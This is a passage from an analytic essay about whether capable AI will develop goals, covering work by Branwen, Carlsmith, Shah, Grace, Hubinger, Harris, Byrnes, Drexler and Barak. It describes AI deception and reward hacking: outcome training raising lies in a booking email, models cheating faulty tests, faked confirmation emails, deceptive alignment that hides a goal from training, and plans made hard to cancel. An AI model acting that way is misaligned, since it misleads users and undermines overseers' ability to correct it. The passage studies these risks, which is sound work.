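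### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later expanded) makes the fullest case that agents will outcompete tools. He uses "agent" to mean an AI that acts by itself and learns by reinforcement. His economic argument is that having a person approve every action is slow and expensive, and that the person eventually makes more mistakes than she corrects.

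Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the delay. If a share *p* of a job's time goes on the part that someone speeds up, and that part becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Branwen applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, *p* is one half, and improving the program can at most double the speed. Once the program is fast, a firm can get much more speed only by removing the supervisor. It might even replace her with an AI that is worse in most respects but much quicker or cheaper.

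The person may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and the person picked from the moves it suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a misplaced click. He sees a similar loss of skill in drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking. Chess is a favourable case for his argument, though, because everyone can see who won and a lost game does no harm. A person's judgement could stay valuable for longer in work where mistakes do harm or are hard to notice.

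YouTube provides a commercial example. Its engineers replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning. Branwen quotes the lead author of the work, who in 2019 called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The new system accounted for the later effects of its recommendations, which let it, in the lead author's words, "lead the users toward a different state". YouTube wanted an AI with a longer horizon only because it produced better results.

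Branwen thinks that customers want outcomes and accept advice only as a substitute. Someone who asks for directions would rather be at the destination without having to drive. He allows that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or stop it in some places, but he expects the economic pressure to continue.

### When autonomy pays and when checking does

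Approving an AI's work step by step can take a person much longer than the work takes the AI. Suppose an AI system closes a small firm's monthly accounts in 100 steps, which include matching payments to invoices and paying suppliers. Each step takes the AI five seconds, so the whole job takes about 8 minutes. If the bookkeeper spends two minutes approving each step, the job takes about 208 minutes, or 25 times as long. The AI's own work is then only 4% of the total, so a faster AI could save at most about 8 minutes.

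If the AI makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and mistakes are independent of one another, its chance of completing all 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Nearly two-thirds of unchecked runs would therefore contain at least one mistake.

Autonomy still saves time if mistakes are easy to spot and undo. For example, the totals might fail to balance whenever something has gone wrong, and the bookkeeper might be able to delete the bad run and start again. The AI would then need about 2.7 attempts on average, taking 23 minutes in all, which is nine times faster than approving every step.

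Checking pays if the mistakes do enough damage. Suppose that the AI sends money to the wrong suppliers, and that a flawed run costs the firm as much as *D* minutes of the bookkeeper's time. Approving every step takes her 200 minutes. If she catches every mistake, this is worthwhile when

*D* × (1 − 0.99^100) > 200,

which holds when *D* is more than about 315 minutes, or a little over five hours. The threshold rises quickly as the AI becomes more reliable.

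| Errors per step | Runs without an error | Loss above which approving every step pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 3.4 hours |
| 1% | 37% | 5.3 hours |
| 0.1% | 90% | 35 hours |
| 0.01% | 99% | 335 hours |

This supports Branwen's view that the pressure to remove people grows as AI improves. But people may respond to a better AI by giving it longer jobs, in which mistakes become likely again. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a job of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake. Approving all 1,000 steps would take more than 33 hours, so it is worthwhile only if a flawed run does the firm more damage than losing about 53 hours of work. Longer jobs therefore strengthen the case for approving every step only if mistakes in them also do more damage.

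The table also probably overstates how many mistakes the bookkeeper would catch, because someone who has approved 80 correct steps in a row may hardly look at the next one. If she misses half of the mistakes, her 208 minutes of work raise the share of perfect runs from 37% to only about 61%.

She would often do better to approve only the steps that are hard to undo. If five of the 100 steps send money, checking those adds 10 minutes and brings the job to about 18 minutes. The AI would work alone between approvals, perhaps for 20 steps at a time. An AI doing a job like this is more useful with a lot of autonomy and a few well-placed checks.

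### How choosing could make a system cleverer

Branwen puts more weight on a different argument, that a tool could not be as intelligent as an agent because learning involves many choices. A system can choose what to look at, how long to think, which examples to study and which experiments to run, and one that makes these choices well will learn more efficiently. Advocates of tool AI tend to assume instead that a tool could be just as intelligent and merely lack the ability to act.

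Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a new plastic melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees. If someone gives it test results from random temperatures, it will need about a thousand of them to find the answer to within a degree. If it picks its own tests, it needs only ten, because it can try 512 degrees first, then 256 or 768 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Branwen cites a theoretical result of this kind for a simple problem. To reduce its error to ε, a learner that takes whatever data it receives needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to 1/ε, while a learner that chooses its examples needs a number that grows only with log(1/ε).

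He finds similar gains at every level of an AI system. Within a single calculation, an attention mechanism lets a neural network focus on the parts of a sentence or image that matter most. During training, a system can focus on the hardest examples. A network that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would benefit from selecting more photographs of cats to learn from. AI can also help design the next network. Outside the computer, a robot learning to grip things must try movements and build on the ones that nearly worked, because random arm movements would include almost no successful grips.

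AlphaGo is his clearest case. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, found positions that no human game contained, and became better than any person. Programs that learn only from human games can have serious trouble against certain very bad strategies, because no human player in their data tried them.

Branwen also argues, in what he calls a trivial proof, that an agent can do anything a tool can do, because it can always decline to act, and that it can do better whenever acting helps. He says the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. He also grants that such systems are harder to build and can need far more computation to train. The proof covers only performance, so a builder who worries about what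 an agent might do with its extra options still has a reason to prefer a tool.

The argument shows that making choices helps a system learn, but most of the choices on Branwen's list have little to do with goals in the outside world. For example, the system with the plastic runs ten tests and stops, and an attention mechanism works just as well in a program that only translates. The argument comes closer to showing that a system would have goals in cases like the robot's, where the system has to act on the world to learn about it. In those cases, someone who insists on a pure tool may have to accept a less capable one.

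An older post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes another way for a tool to turn into an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A reader objected that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. The objection works for tools that consider only a narrow range of plans, but not for a planner that could consider changes to its own software. The author admitted that it would take much more work to show how far the example applies to real systems. Another reader had the more ordinary worry that people might turn a tool into an agent little by little, because each small addition seemed like a good idea at the time. This worry fits the economic argument well.

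### Carlsmith's incentive premise

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith turns the empirical premise into a forecast. He asks whether people will have strong incentives to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The AI he describes would also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and would understand the world well enough to see what it would gain from having power over people.

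Carlsmith's main reason for expecting people to build goal-directed AI is that it is useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all involve working out which actions lead to a desired result. Planning is especially valuable in new situations that leave little room for trial and error. An AI that can't plan would be severely limited, and he thinks this applies even to systems that only give information, since they may need to plan which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

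He also expects the available techniques to push developers toward building systems that plan. Separate tools might be able to do a thousand different jobs, but the cheapest way to automate those jobs could be to train one general planner that learns each one from a few examples. Finally, if developers train a system hard enough at a task such as predicting text, it may start to plan internally as a by-product of its sophistication, without their intending it or even noticing.

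Carlsmith counts all of this as incentive, and uses tables to explain why. If people will pay well for tables, and the only cheap way to make one is from flammable wood, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if no customer wants a table to be flammable.

Carlsmith has substantial doubts, however. Translating a language or classifying proteins doesn't seem to require much planning, and other valuable work may not either. Specialised systems may suit many jobs better, just as factories benefit from specialised workers. People may also avoid systems that plan because they are dangerous. Carlsmith thinks that predictions of the form "humans use this ability for the task, so AI will need it too" have a poor record. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 managed with rather little understanding of their surroundings, though one might have expected them to need a broad understanding.

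In 2021 he gave this premise a probability of 80%, assuming such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. He gave that assumption 65%, so the chance of both was about 52%. He put the probability of his whole argument, which ends in an existential catastrophe by 2070, at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. These are one person's judgements from a time when GPT-3, a program that continues a piece of text, was a leading language model.

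Carlsmith's 80% estimate relies on a definition of planning that doesn't require long-term or constant objectives. The definition includes systems that have an objective only after someone gives them a task. Even AlphaGo meets it, though AlphaGo lacks the understanding of power that Carlsmith also requires. Someone could therefore accept his estimate and still doubt that people will want machines with lasting goals of their own.

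### Whether the machine has the goal

Shah's reservation about the baker applies to much of this case. If a person supplies the goal and a machine supplies the ideas, the two together pursue an outcome, but the machine itself may not.

Shah gives the example of Google Maps, which plans well but has no tendency to gather resources or keep itself running. One reviewer of his work considered the example irrelevant, because people gave Google Maps its model of the world, while a generally intelligent system would build its own and learn that resources are useful. That difference is real, but a system may predict that more money would help and still do nothing to get it, like Shah's hypothetical machine that only twitches.

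The reviewer also thought it makes little difference whether a person or the AI carries out the plan. If the person follows a plan she can't understand, she is only an extension of the AI. If she does understand it, she may as well review it and then let the AI carry it out.

Branwen concludes that even Google Maps has in effect evolved into an agent. He assumes that Google constantly tests different versions on its users and keeps whatever increases traffic and advertising revenue. Drivers who follow the routes also change road traffic, and the results feed back into the service. One could equally say that Google has the goal and the software is a means to it. This is Shah's point about pairs on a much larger scale.

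Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive shows when that point stops being reassuring. One program proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combination is trying to make the company rich, even though no single program is. Replacing one of the programs with a person makes a difference only if her decisions constrain what the rest of the system does.

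The bookkeeper is in that position when she approves every step, because she can redirect the AI after every five seconds of its work. If she approves nothing, the AI has to find whatever steps will balance the accounts, and for those 8 minutes it is goal-directed by the ordinary definition. Shah's reservation therefore becomes weaker as people delegate more, which they will do if the economic argument is right.

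The remaining part of the reservation is about whose goal it is and how long it lasts. The firm gains nothing from an AI that keeps working on the accounts after the bookkeeper cancels the job, or that still cares about them a year later. Some customers will want much longer projects. A company that hands a department to an AI for five years would want it to look five years ahead, but would still want to be able to change the plan. Of the motives in this debate, only those that Dai described give people a reason to want an AI that would refuse such a change.

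### Shah's later view

Shah returned to the question in the discussion under his 2018 post on coherence. A reviewer had read his thesis as saying that the best way to make AI safe is to build it without goals. Shah replied that he certainly no longer believed this and doubted he ever had. He still thought that people's wish for help shows only that the person and the AI together should be a goal-directed system.

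However, he had changed his mind about the training method. When he wrote the original posts, he thought that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, would not be enough to produce AI with general human abilities. He now thought it had a better chance, which made goal-directed powerful AI seem more likely to him. At first he said it wasn't clear whether the method would lead to goals. Later in the same exchange he called strongly goal-directed systems a likely result, "though not beyond reasonable doubt". His view on usefulness had changed much less. He found it plausible, but not necessary, that an AI would have to carry out the plans it finds.

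By December 2025 Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities). Although he expected AI to have goals, he said in an interview Robert Wiblin recorded that month that catastrophic misalignment, in which AI with the wrong aims causes a disaster, is plausible but unlikely.

Shah also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that well-aligned models will pursue instrumental subgoals too. In the discussion of his five arguments, he had predicted that an AI which takes its goals from a person would lack some of these subgoals, including the incentive to survive at all costs. These remarks can both be true, because an AI closing a firm's accounts has good reason to keep its access to the bank records until it finishes, but no reason to keep it once the bookkeeper tells it to stop.

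## The view that training produces goals whether or not anyone wants them

A developer who wants only a helpful tool still has to train it, and training may give it goals she never asked for. In the lottery of designs, this effect is the part of *r* that would remain if builders had no preference for goal-directed systems. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how a system without goals would get its first weak ones, and how weak goals would become strong. Katja Grace's 2021 argument addresses the second question.

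### How weak goals could grow stronger

Grace accepts that an observer can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function, but she doesn't think this makes coherence irrelevant. A pressure can make some behaviour rare without making it impossible. And whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences that produce its behaviour, not on those an observer could invent to explain it.

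Her example is an AI assistant that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that seems no better than the original. The assistant may have wanted to make exactly those three deals. But if it just prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change.

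Behaviour alone may not reveal a conflict of this kind. Grace imagines two parked cars that look the same from the street. The couple in one are enjoying a chat, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The couple who disagree will probably drive off once they decide, and the others will probably stay.

She sees three ways such conflicts could disappear from AI. A system could notice and correct its own inconsistencies, its designers or its training could favour consistent versions, or consistent systems could outcompete inconsistent ones. She works out only the first case and expects the other two to be similar.

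The argument must also show that a more consistent system would be more goal-directed. Suppose a system will sell a red ball for ten blue balls but will also pay fifteen blue balls for a red one. It loses five blue balls each time a trader takes it through both deals. Grace expects such a system to settle on one price, perhaps twelve, and otherwise behave much as before, rather than lose interest in balls and start wanting something unrelated. Because it wastes less, it gets what it wants more effectively, much as a company does better when it stops cycling through three chief executives with different plans. Grace thinks few systems would end up like Shah's twitching robot this way, since those with preferences would probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks.

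She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and some inconsistency may even have helped them, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal. It is also unclear whether an inconsistent system should want to reform by its own standards, because its preferences conflict about that too. One reader pointed out that a system might fix only the particular weakness. The assistant could learn to refuse gym upgrades, which would stop the loss and remove most of the reason for a deeper change.

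### What has to be there at the start

Ngo replied, in the discussion under Grace's essay, that nobody can yet say what it means for a real system to be internally coherent. Grace's rough test for a preference is whether something tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This is a test of behaviour, so Ngo thinks Shah's objection applies to it too. He compares utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. An engineer trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not learn much about livers, even though real people do have something like health and someone could prove theorems about health points.

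Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that a theory of health points could greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo granted this, but thought that people who use utilities to reason about the design of AI are in the engineer's position. His objection makes the pressure that Grace describes hard to measure, but doesn't show that there is none. We don't need a theory of preferences to see that a couple in a car disagree, though it is much harder to identify conflicting parts within a neural network.

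Shah replied that he had denied only that intelligence by itself makes a system care about anything. He thinks the argument from coherence works if a system does care about things and those things are fairly simple. But he said that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by specialists, might not care about anything, and he thought it questionable whether GPT-3 did.

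The two largely agreed in the end. Grace described a range from no goal-directedness to strong goal-directedness, and a force that pulls systems towards the strong end. The force probably doesn't exist where there is no goal-directedness, and neither of them knew how strong it is elsewhere. Her argument therefore applies only to a system that already has something like preferences, and only if some process can detect when they conflict and change them.

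The makers' own preferences can contribute to this. Suppose a woman refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and her AI then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be consistent if it values red balls more on Tuesdays. But, as Grace notes, the woman and the AI have together done worse than they could have, so she has a reason to change the AI. She would normally do that by training it, and the result depends on what the training strengthens.

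### What prediction and outcome training strengthen

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning. To train it in prediction, they give the system a passage that somebody wrote, and it assigns a probability *p* to each possible next word. They then adjust the system's internal numbers in the direction

∇ log *p*(word that came next | earlier words),

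which is the direction that most quickly raises the probability of the word in the passage. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the system produces the words itself, and the adjustment is

*R* × ∇ log *p*(word the system produced | earlier words),

where *R* is the score for the whole attempt. The formulas are almost the same, but *R* depends on what happened after the system produced the word.

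When a system is trained to predict the next word, the earlier words come from a finished passage and stay the same whatever it outputs. Training therefore can't reinforce an output for making later words easier to predict. In a May 2026 argument that AI will probably come to seek power, Alec Harris says that a system trained this way is blind to consequences. For example, it has no incentive to gather computing power in order to predict better, because computing power gained at one word wouldn't improve its score at the next. It can still produce text in pursuit of a goal when it imitates a person who has one.

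Suppose an AI has to book a table for six at a busy restaurant by email. People open such emails in three ways. The numbers below are invented. In each round of outcome training, the AI sends many emails, using the three openings in its current proportions. The developers then train it to match the proportions among the emails that got a table.

| Opening | Share of human emails | Chance of a table | Share after 5 rounds | Share after 10 rounds | Share after 20 rounds |
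|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for eight o'clock | 70% | 40% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Offers any time from seven to nine | 25% | 70% | 64% | 56% | 26% |
| Claims falsely to have booked already | 5% | 80% | 25% | 43% | 74% |

If the developers train the AI only to predict human emails, about 5% of the emails it writes will contain a lie, however long the training continues. Training it on outcomes raises that share to nearly three-quarters after 20 rounds, though nobody wanted a dishonest assistant and the lie works only slightly better than a flexible request.

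Most valuable jobs take many steps, and training on outcomes reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including steps that looked pointless when the AI took them. Conditions also vary. An AI booking a table may find the restaurant full, closed for a wedding or slow to answer. If ten obstacles are equally common and a fixed script handles only one, the script will succeed a tenth of the time. An AI that checks what has gone wrong and chooses its next step accordingly might succeed nine times out of ten. Training on outcomes across varied tasks therefore favours goal-directed behaviour.

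### A collection of habits or a search

A system could behave like this without searching for anything, because it might have learned a separate habit for each obstacle, like the program that plays noughts and crosses from a table. Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined the alternative, learned optimisation, in 2019. In their account, the training process is itself a search, and it may produce a system that searches through possible plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the system.

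They explain with a simple formula why varied tasks make this more likely. Let *P* be the total effort that training can put into improving the system, and let *N* be the number of different situations the system must handle. Training could spread its effort over a separate response to each situation, which gives each one *P*/*N*. Or it could use some of the effort, *f*(*x*), to build a search ability of strength *x* that helps in every situation. The system's strength in each situation is then

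(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose that training has *P* = 10,000 units of optimization power, and that building a system whose own search adds *x* units in every situation takes *f*(*x*) = *x*² of them. The rest is divided equally among the situations to tune a separate response to each. With ten situations, the best value of *x* is 5, and the total for each situation is 1,002.5, hardly better than the 1,000 available from separate responses alone. With 100 situations, the best value is 50, and the total is 125 rather than 100. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so a table of stored answers is good enough. A system that has to repair any software a customer sends can't have a stored answer for each piece.

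The AI may also learn a different objective from the one the developers intended. If every successful booking in training ended with a confirmation email, an AI that aims to reserve a table would score the same as one that aims to produce the email. Once in use, the second AI might write the email itself without booking anything, and six people would arrive at the restaurant to find no table.

Hubinger and colleagues described how such systems could arise and what would encourage them, but this doesn't show that any particular training method creates them. Habits can be quite general, and a network may combine thousands of them to cover most of the situations it meets. One sceptic about coherence thinks that people and language models both consist of habits triggered by different contexts, so making a system more capable need not unify it. If so, a trained system could be good at reaching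 outcomes in familiar conditions but fall back on an irrelevant habit in strange ones.

### Why training in episodes may shorten the horizon

The length of a training episode matters as much as what the score measures. Suppose a robot can deliver 40 parcels a day. If it spends an hour servicing its van, it delivers only 36 that day but 41 on each of the next nine, which raises its ten-day total from 400 to 405. Training will strengthen the habit of servicing the van if each episode lasts ten days, but weaken it if each lasts one day, because the episode then ends before the robot can make up the four lost parcels. This is why Shah expected that a system trained in short episodes would pursue a goal only until the episode ended.

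The limit applies to behaviour that lowers a system's score during the episode. Training does little to shape what the system would do about later days if the system never gets a chance to affect them. A robot trained with a van that needs no servicing might learn a goal about today's parcels or about parcels in general, and it would score the same either way.

Hubinger and colleagues raised a more troubling possibility, deceptive alignment. If a system already has a goal that extends beyond the episode, and understands that training will change that goal if it scores badly, it may do whatever scores well now to keep the goal for later. Short episodes would not stop such a system from caring about the long term, because it would be scoring well in each episode to protect its long-term goal. Deceptive alignment requires a system to know a good deal about its own training and to have a lasting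 goal before training can remove it, so short episodes still offer some protection while systems lack either. That protection weakens as developers train AI on longer projects.

### The exchange of 2026

In a 2026 dispute about training and coherence under Shah's old post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Yudkowsky wrote that the post seemed to miss how the argument works. He returned to the system that pays a penny for each swap in a circle of fruit, and argued that strategies that run in circles will score worse in almost any training environment that scores later outcomes. Evolution likewise explains why animals mostly behave as if their desires were ranked. Yudkowsky answered the objection that an AI might prefer histories with circular trades by saying that reinforcement learning "would crush out infinite preferences over histories like that". He cited the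 July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face as evidence.

A reply, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, divided the argument into two parts. The first must show that outcomes matter to the system, and the second says that a highly competent system to which outcomes matter will pursue dangerous instrumental subgoals. Coherence arguments support the second part, and Shah's point was that the first needs separate support. According to the reply, training could provide it. Developers already score systems by their results when they use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right or a piece of software works. But the first part then depends on how developers train systems, and nobody has derived it from intelligence.

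This verdict seems right. Yudkowsky's claim about training may well be true, but Shah could accept it without changing his post. Another participant objected that the term "coherence arguments" had always included reasoning about training, but that is a disagreement about terminology.

Reinforcement learning removes only those preferences over histories that lower the score, so the claim that it removes such preferences in general is also too broad. An AI that liked to begin every email with the same greeting would keep this preference if restaurants didn't mind. The score can also depend on the history. Suppose someone reads the AI's emails and gives no credit for a table if she notices that the AI lied to get it. If she notices a share *d* of the lies, lying earns credit with probability 0.8 × (1 − *d*), while a flexible request earns it with probability 0.7. Lying is therefore less likely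 to earn credit than a flexible request once she notices more than one lie in eight. Training would then favour an AI that cares, or acts as if it cared, about how it got the table. It might also favour lies that are harder to notice, so the result depends on how good the checking is.

The participants debated whether selection makes everyone care about outcomes, using the example of a classroom where pupils run a pretend stock market. None of the pupils wants to end the lesson rich. They just want the prices to show funny numbers like 69 and 666. One participant, who apparently wrote the reply to Yudkowsky, said that this market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Another answered that the pranksters would soon run out of money, so pupils who traded consistently would dominate the market. Each answer is right for some classrooms. If no pupil wants money, nobody will trade consistently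 to make it, and if the teacher hands out fresh money every lesson, the pranksters can carry on all term. Competition selects for caring about an outcome only if some competitors already pursue it and those who fail to get it lose their place.

### Long tasks

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that an AI's ability to complete long tasks goes together with wanting things. He defines wanting purely by behaviour: a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it despite a wide variety of obstacles. No one can plan a large engineering project in full detail, because suppliers fail, tests give surprising results and the first design doesn't work. A system that finishes the project must have returned to its aim after each surprise. Soares therefore thinks that AI's weakness at long tasks in 2023 and its apparent lack of wants were much the same fact.

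His argument is strong while the project is running, partly because it is close to true by definition. It is weaker about what happens at the end, since such a system could still stop when someone cancels the job, like the AI that closes a firm's accounts. The project also doesn't always need one system to steer it. As with Shah's baker, a person could decide after each short job what the AI should do next, unless this is too slow or she can't follow the work.

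Harris thinks that the AI of 2026 does not seek power outright mainly because developers have not trained it enough on long tasks. He expects it to become more concerned with consequences if developers spend a larger share of their computing on reinforcement learning, give the AI longer tasks, and choose tasks that demand more general problem-solving. An action's later effects hardly enter the score in a short task, so the score mostly reflects the action's own merits, whereas in a long task the action's value comes largely from what it makes possible later. Training on varied tasks helps the AI learn to choose actions for their later effects as a general approach, which it then applies to new tasks.

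He suggests that early signs would look quite ordinary. An AI might avoid distractions during a job, or start by getting access to a server it will need. He also thinks that imitation provides a buffer. Developers train a model on human text before they use reinforcement learning, and he believes this makes the imitated character harder to change. Acting decently also does little harm to performance on most tasks, since an AI doesn't have to be ruthless to do well in mathematics. But he expects developers to use up the buffer, because AI that cares about consequences is useful for making money and speeding up AI research, and a laboratory that holds back may lose its lead to a competitor.

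The argument could fail if training on long tasks doesn't give an AI a general concern for the future. An AI might learn to plan a year ahead when it manages a building project but remain uninterested in the future when someone asks it for a recipe. The argument could also fail if the buffer grows along with the training, for instance because developers score the AI's conduct throughout a long task as well as its result. Ngo pointed out that an AI with small goals would have little use for power. Harris himself expects such systems to be harder, but not impossible, to align with what people want.

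### Imitation, reward and preferences that only partly concern outcomes

In his essay *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes gives imitation even more credit for the good behaviour of existing systems. He thinks that when a language model does something clever, the explanation is 99% that a person would write the same thing in similar circumstances. He calls this imitation a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because nothing like it happens in people. Someone who sees Ahmed waiting in a queue learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but joins it only if he wants ice cream or wants to fit in. A model that learns to predict text about queueing can produce the same text without either desire.

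He supports his estimate with partly made-up figures for a hard mathematical proof. A model with random settings might give the correct proof with probability 10^−50. Prediction training raises this to 0.1%, training on people's or another AI's judgements of its answers raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards raises it to 30%. Prediction training therefore supplies about 156 doublings of the probability, or about 95% of the total, and the later stages supply about eight. But those last eight doublings turn a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time, so a small share of the total improvement can include most of what makes a system useful, and perhaps most of what makes it dangerous.

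Byrnes divides a model's possible behaviour into three kinds: nice and staying nice, nice until there is a chance to betray people, and incoherent or bad-tempered. Human text contains much more sincere niceness than elaborate treachery, so a model trained on it starts with a high ratio of the first kind to the second. Training on people's approval removes most of the third kind, but it can't improve the ratio because the first two look the same to whoever is judging. Training on results may then make the ratio worse by strengthening whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating. Byrnes says early versions of this training used faulty tests that models could pass by cheating. He expects developers to fix the faults, but doesn't know whether they can ever make models more competent without making them any less honest.

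He is much more worried about a future kind of AI that would learn the way he thinks brains do, entirely from reward and without imitating anyone. It would use what it learned from watching people to get what it wanted, and he thinks it would be ruthless by default. He thinks people mostly aren't ruthless because their brains have innate drives that make kindness and fitting in rewarding. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that would do the same for an AI, and he is working on that problem.

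Much of the forecast depends on whether this new kind of AI arrives. If language models trained mainly on human text remain the most capable systems, his stronger claims don't apply to them, though he warns that he would worry more if more of their ability came from reinforcement learning. The claim about ruthlessness also depends on nobody finding a suitable reward function, and he does not say that developers can't find one.

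Even he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and he lists preferences about consequences as one of their disagreements. An AI could care about future outcomes and also about other things, such as following a rule or keeping its promises. One worry is that the part of the system that pursues outcomes would gradually get rid of these other concerns. A man who is disgusted by insects but needs some for a project may pay someone else to collect them, and if his disgust kept getting in the way, he might be glad to lose it. Omohundro expected AI to get around its built-in aversions in a similar way.

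Some preferences should survive this better than an aversion, because they are about how the world is throughout a period, not only at its end. Suppose an AI wants a certain woman to have power in 50 years. Its best plan might be to lock her up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can and give it to her at the end. If it wants her to have power throughout the 50 years, that plan fails, and the AI has no reason to build a successor that would follow it. But a developer who scored only the situation after 50 years would give both AIs full marks, so to train the second he would also have to score what happened to her along the way.

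## The view that capable AI can be built without goals of its own

Shah's twitching robot shows that a machine can lack goals, but nobody would pay for the robot. A serious alternative to goal-directed AI would have to do the hard work people want from agents about as well as agents would. Some proposals leave it to people to act, while others describe agents that take their direction from someone else. Katja Grace argues that AI could have goals in a sense too weak to be dangerous.

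### Tools and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people who worried about AI had neglected the possibility of building it as a tool rather than an agent. In his description, an agent calculates which action would score highest on some measure and then performs it. A tool does the same calculation but shows a person the result, with the likely effects and the alternatives. For example, if a hospital wants to shorten its waiting list, an agent would start rebooking patients, while a tool would print five possible schedules with the expected wait under each, and the manager could reject them all. Both need the same knowledge of the hospital, so acting looks like an extra step that a builder can leave out.

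In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler extended this idea from single tools to many AI services. He proposed that these services, each with a bounded job, could together do the work people expect from one superintelligent agent. Shah includes this among his alternatives in *AI safety without goal directed behavior* and sketches how two services might share a long project. One spends an hour writing a plan. The other spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for whatever comes after it. Each might be goal-directed for its hour, but neither would be trying to affect anything later.

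Suppose services like these spend ten years building a railway. If the government cancels it, no service has a reason to object, because each one's task ends within the hour. The plan could still be dangerous, because a planner looking for the surest way to get the railway built might include a step that makes the project hard to cancel. The next service would carry out that step just as it would order concrete. Short tasks therefore protect people only if someone reads and understands the plan.

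Wei Dai doubted that alternatives to goal-directed agents could compete. He wrote that a goal-directed agent is efficient "for free", while the builders of an alternative have to achieve both efficiency and safety, and competition may push them back towards something like an agent. Shah replied that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, so an alternative doesn't have to fully match its apparent efficiency, provided that builders recognise the danger. Neither could settle this by experiment, because nobody in 2019 had a general-purpose AI of either kind to test on hard tasks.

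### A large predictor with a thin acting layer

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that most of an AI's intelligence can come from a part that has no goals. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he says that he is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram frame, but that with a forklift he is stronger. A language model could add intelligence to its user as a forklift adds strength to its driver. The driver could also be a small AI layer, which developers make by training the model somewhat further or giving it a suitable prompt.

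Barak has replied to Gwern Branwen's claim that agents will be more intelligent than tools. He agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. But he thinks intelligence comes from the amount of computation used in training, and that the best way to use a lot of computation is to predict existing text. In 2023 he estimated that prediction took up more than 99.9% of the training of a model like ChatGPT. The model went through a trillion or more small adjustments while learning to predict, and fewer than a million afterwards. He argued that it could not make a trillion adjustments if it had to act and wait for a reward each time.

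This last point in Barak's argument is strongest for long tasks. A million copies of a model working at once can make a trillion one-second attempts in 12 days, but a trillion one-hour attempts would take them 114 years. However, a long attempt also gives a model more to learn from than a short one.

If Barak is right, the part of an AI system that developers need to align is separate from the part that makes it intelligent, and it may be small enough to study closely. A malicious agent would also have no automatic advantage, since other agents could use the same predictor. He expects this to produce many competing agents instead of a single dominant one, but says that having many may not be any safer.

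However, a layer's share of the computation is a poor measure of what it contributes. As Byrnes illustrated with invented figures for a mathematical proof, a small share of the improvement can include most of what makes a system useful. Barak's 99.9% also describes training budgets in 2023, and it falls if developers spend more on reinforcement learning. His argument makes it plausible that an agent can get most of its knowledge from a predictor without goals. He doesn't claim, and his argument doesn't show, that the predictor could do an agent's hardest work without the acting layer.

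### Agents that take their direction from someone else

A system can act without a person approving every step and still lack lasting goals of its own. Shah and the people who discussed his posts considered several such designs.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Instrumental subgoals that should be absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily planner | An instruction each morning | Actions until the evening | Gathering resources for later days, or resisting tomorrow's instruction |
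| Imitator | Records of what a person does | What she would do in the present situation | Any that she doesn't have herself |
| Approval-directed agent | A person's ratings of actions | The action she would rate highest after long thought | Any that she would disapprove of |
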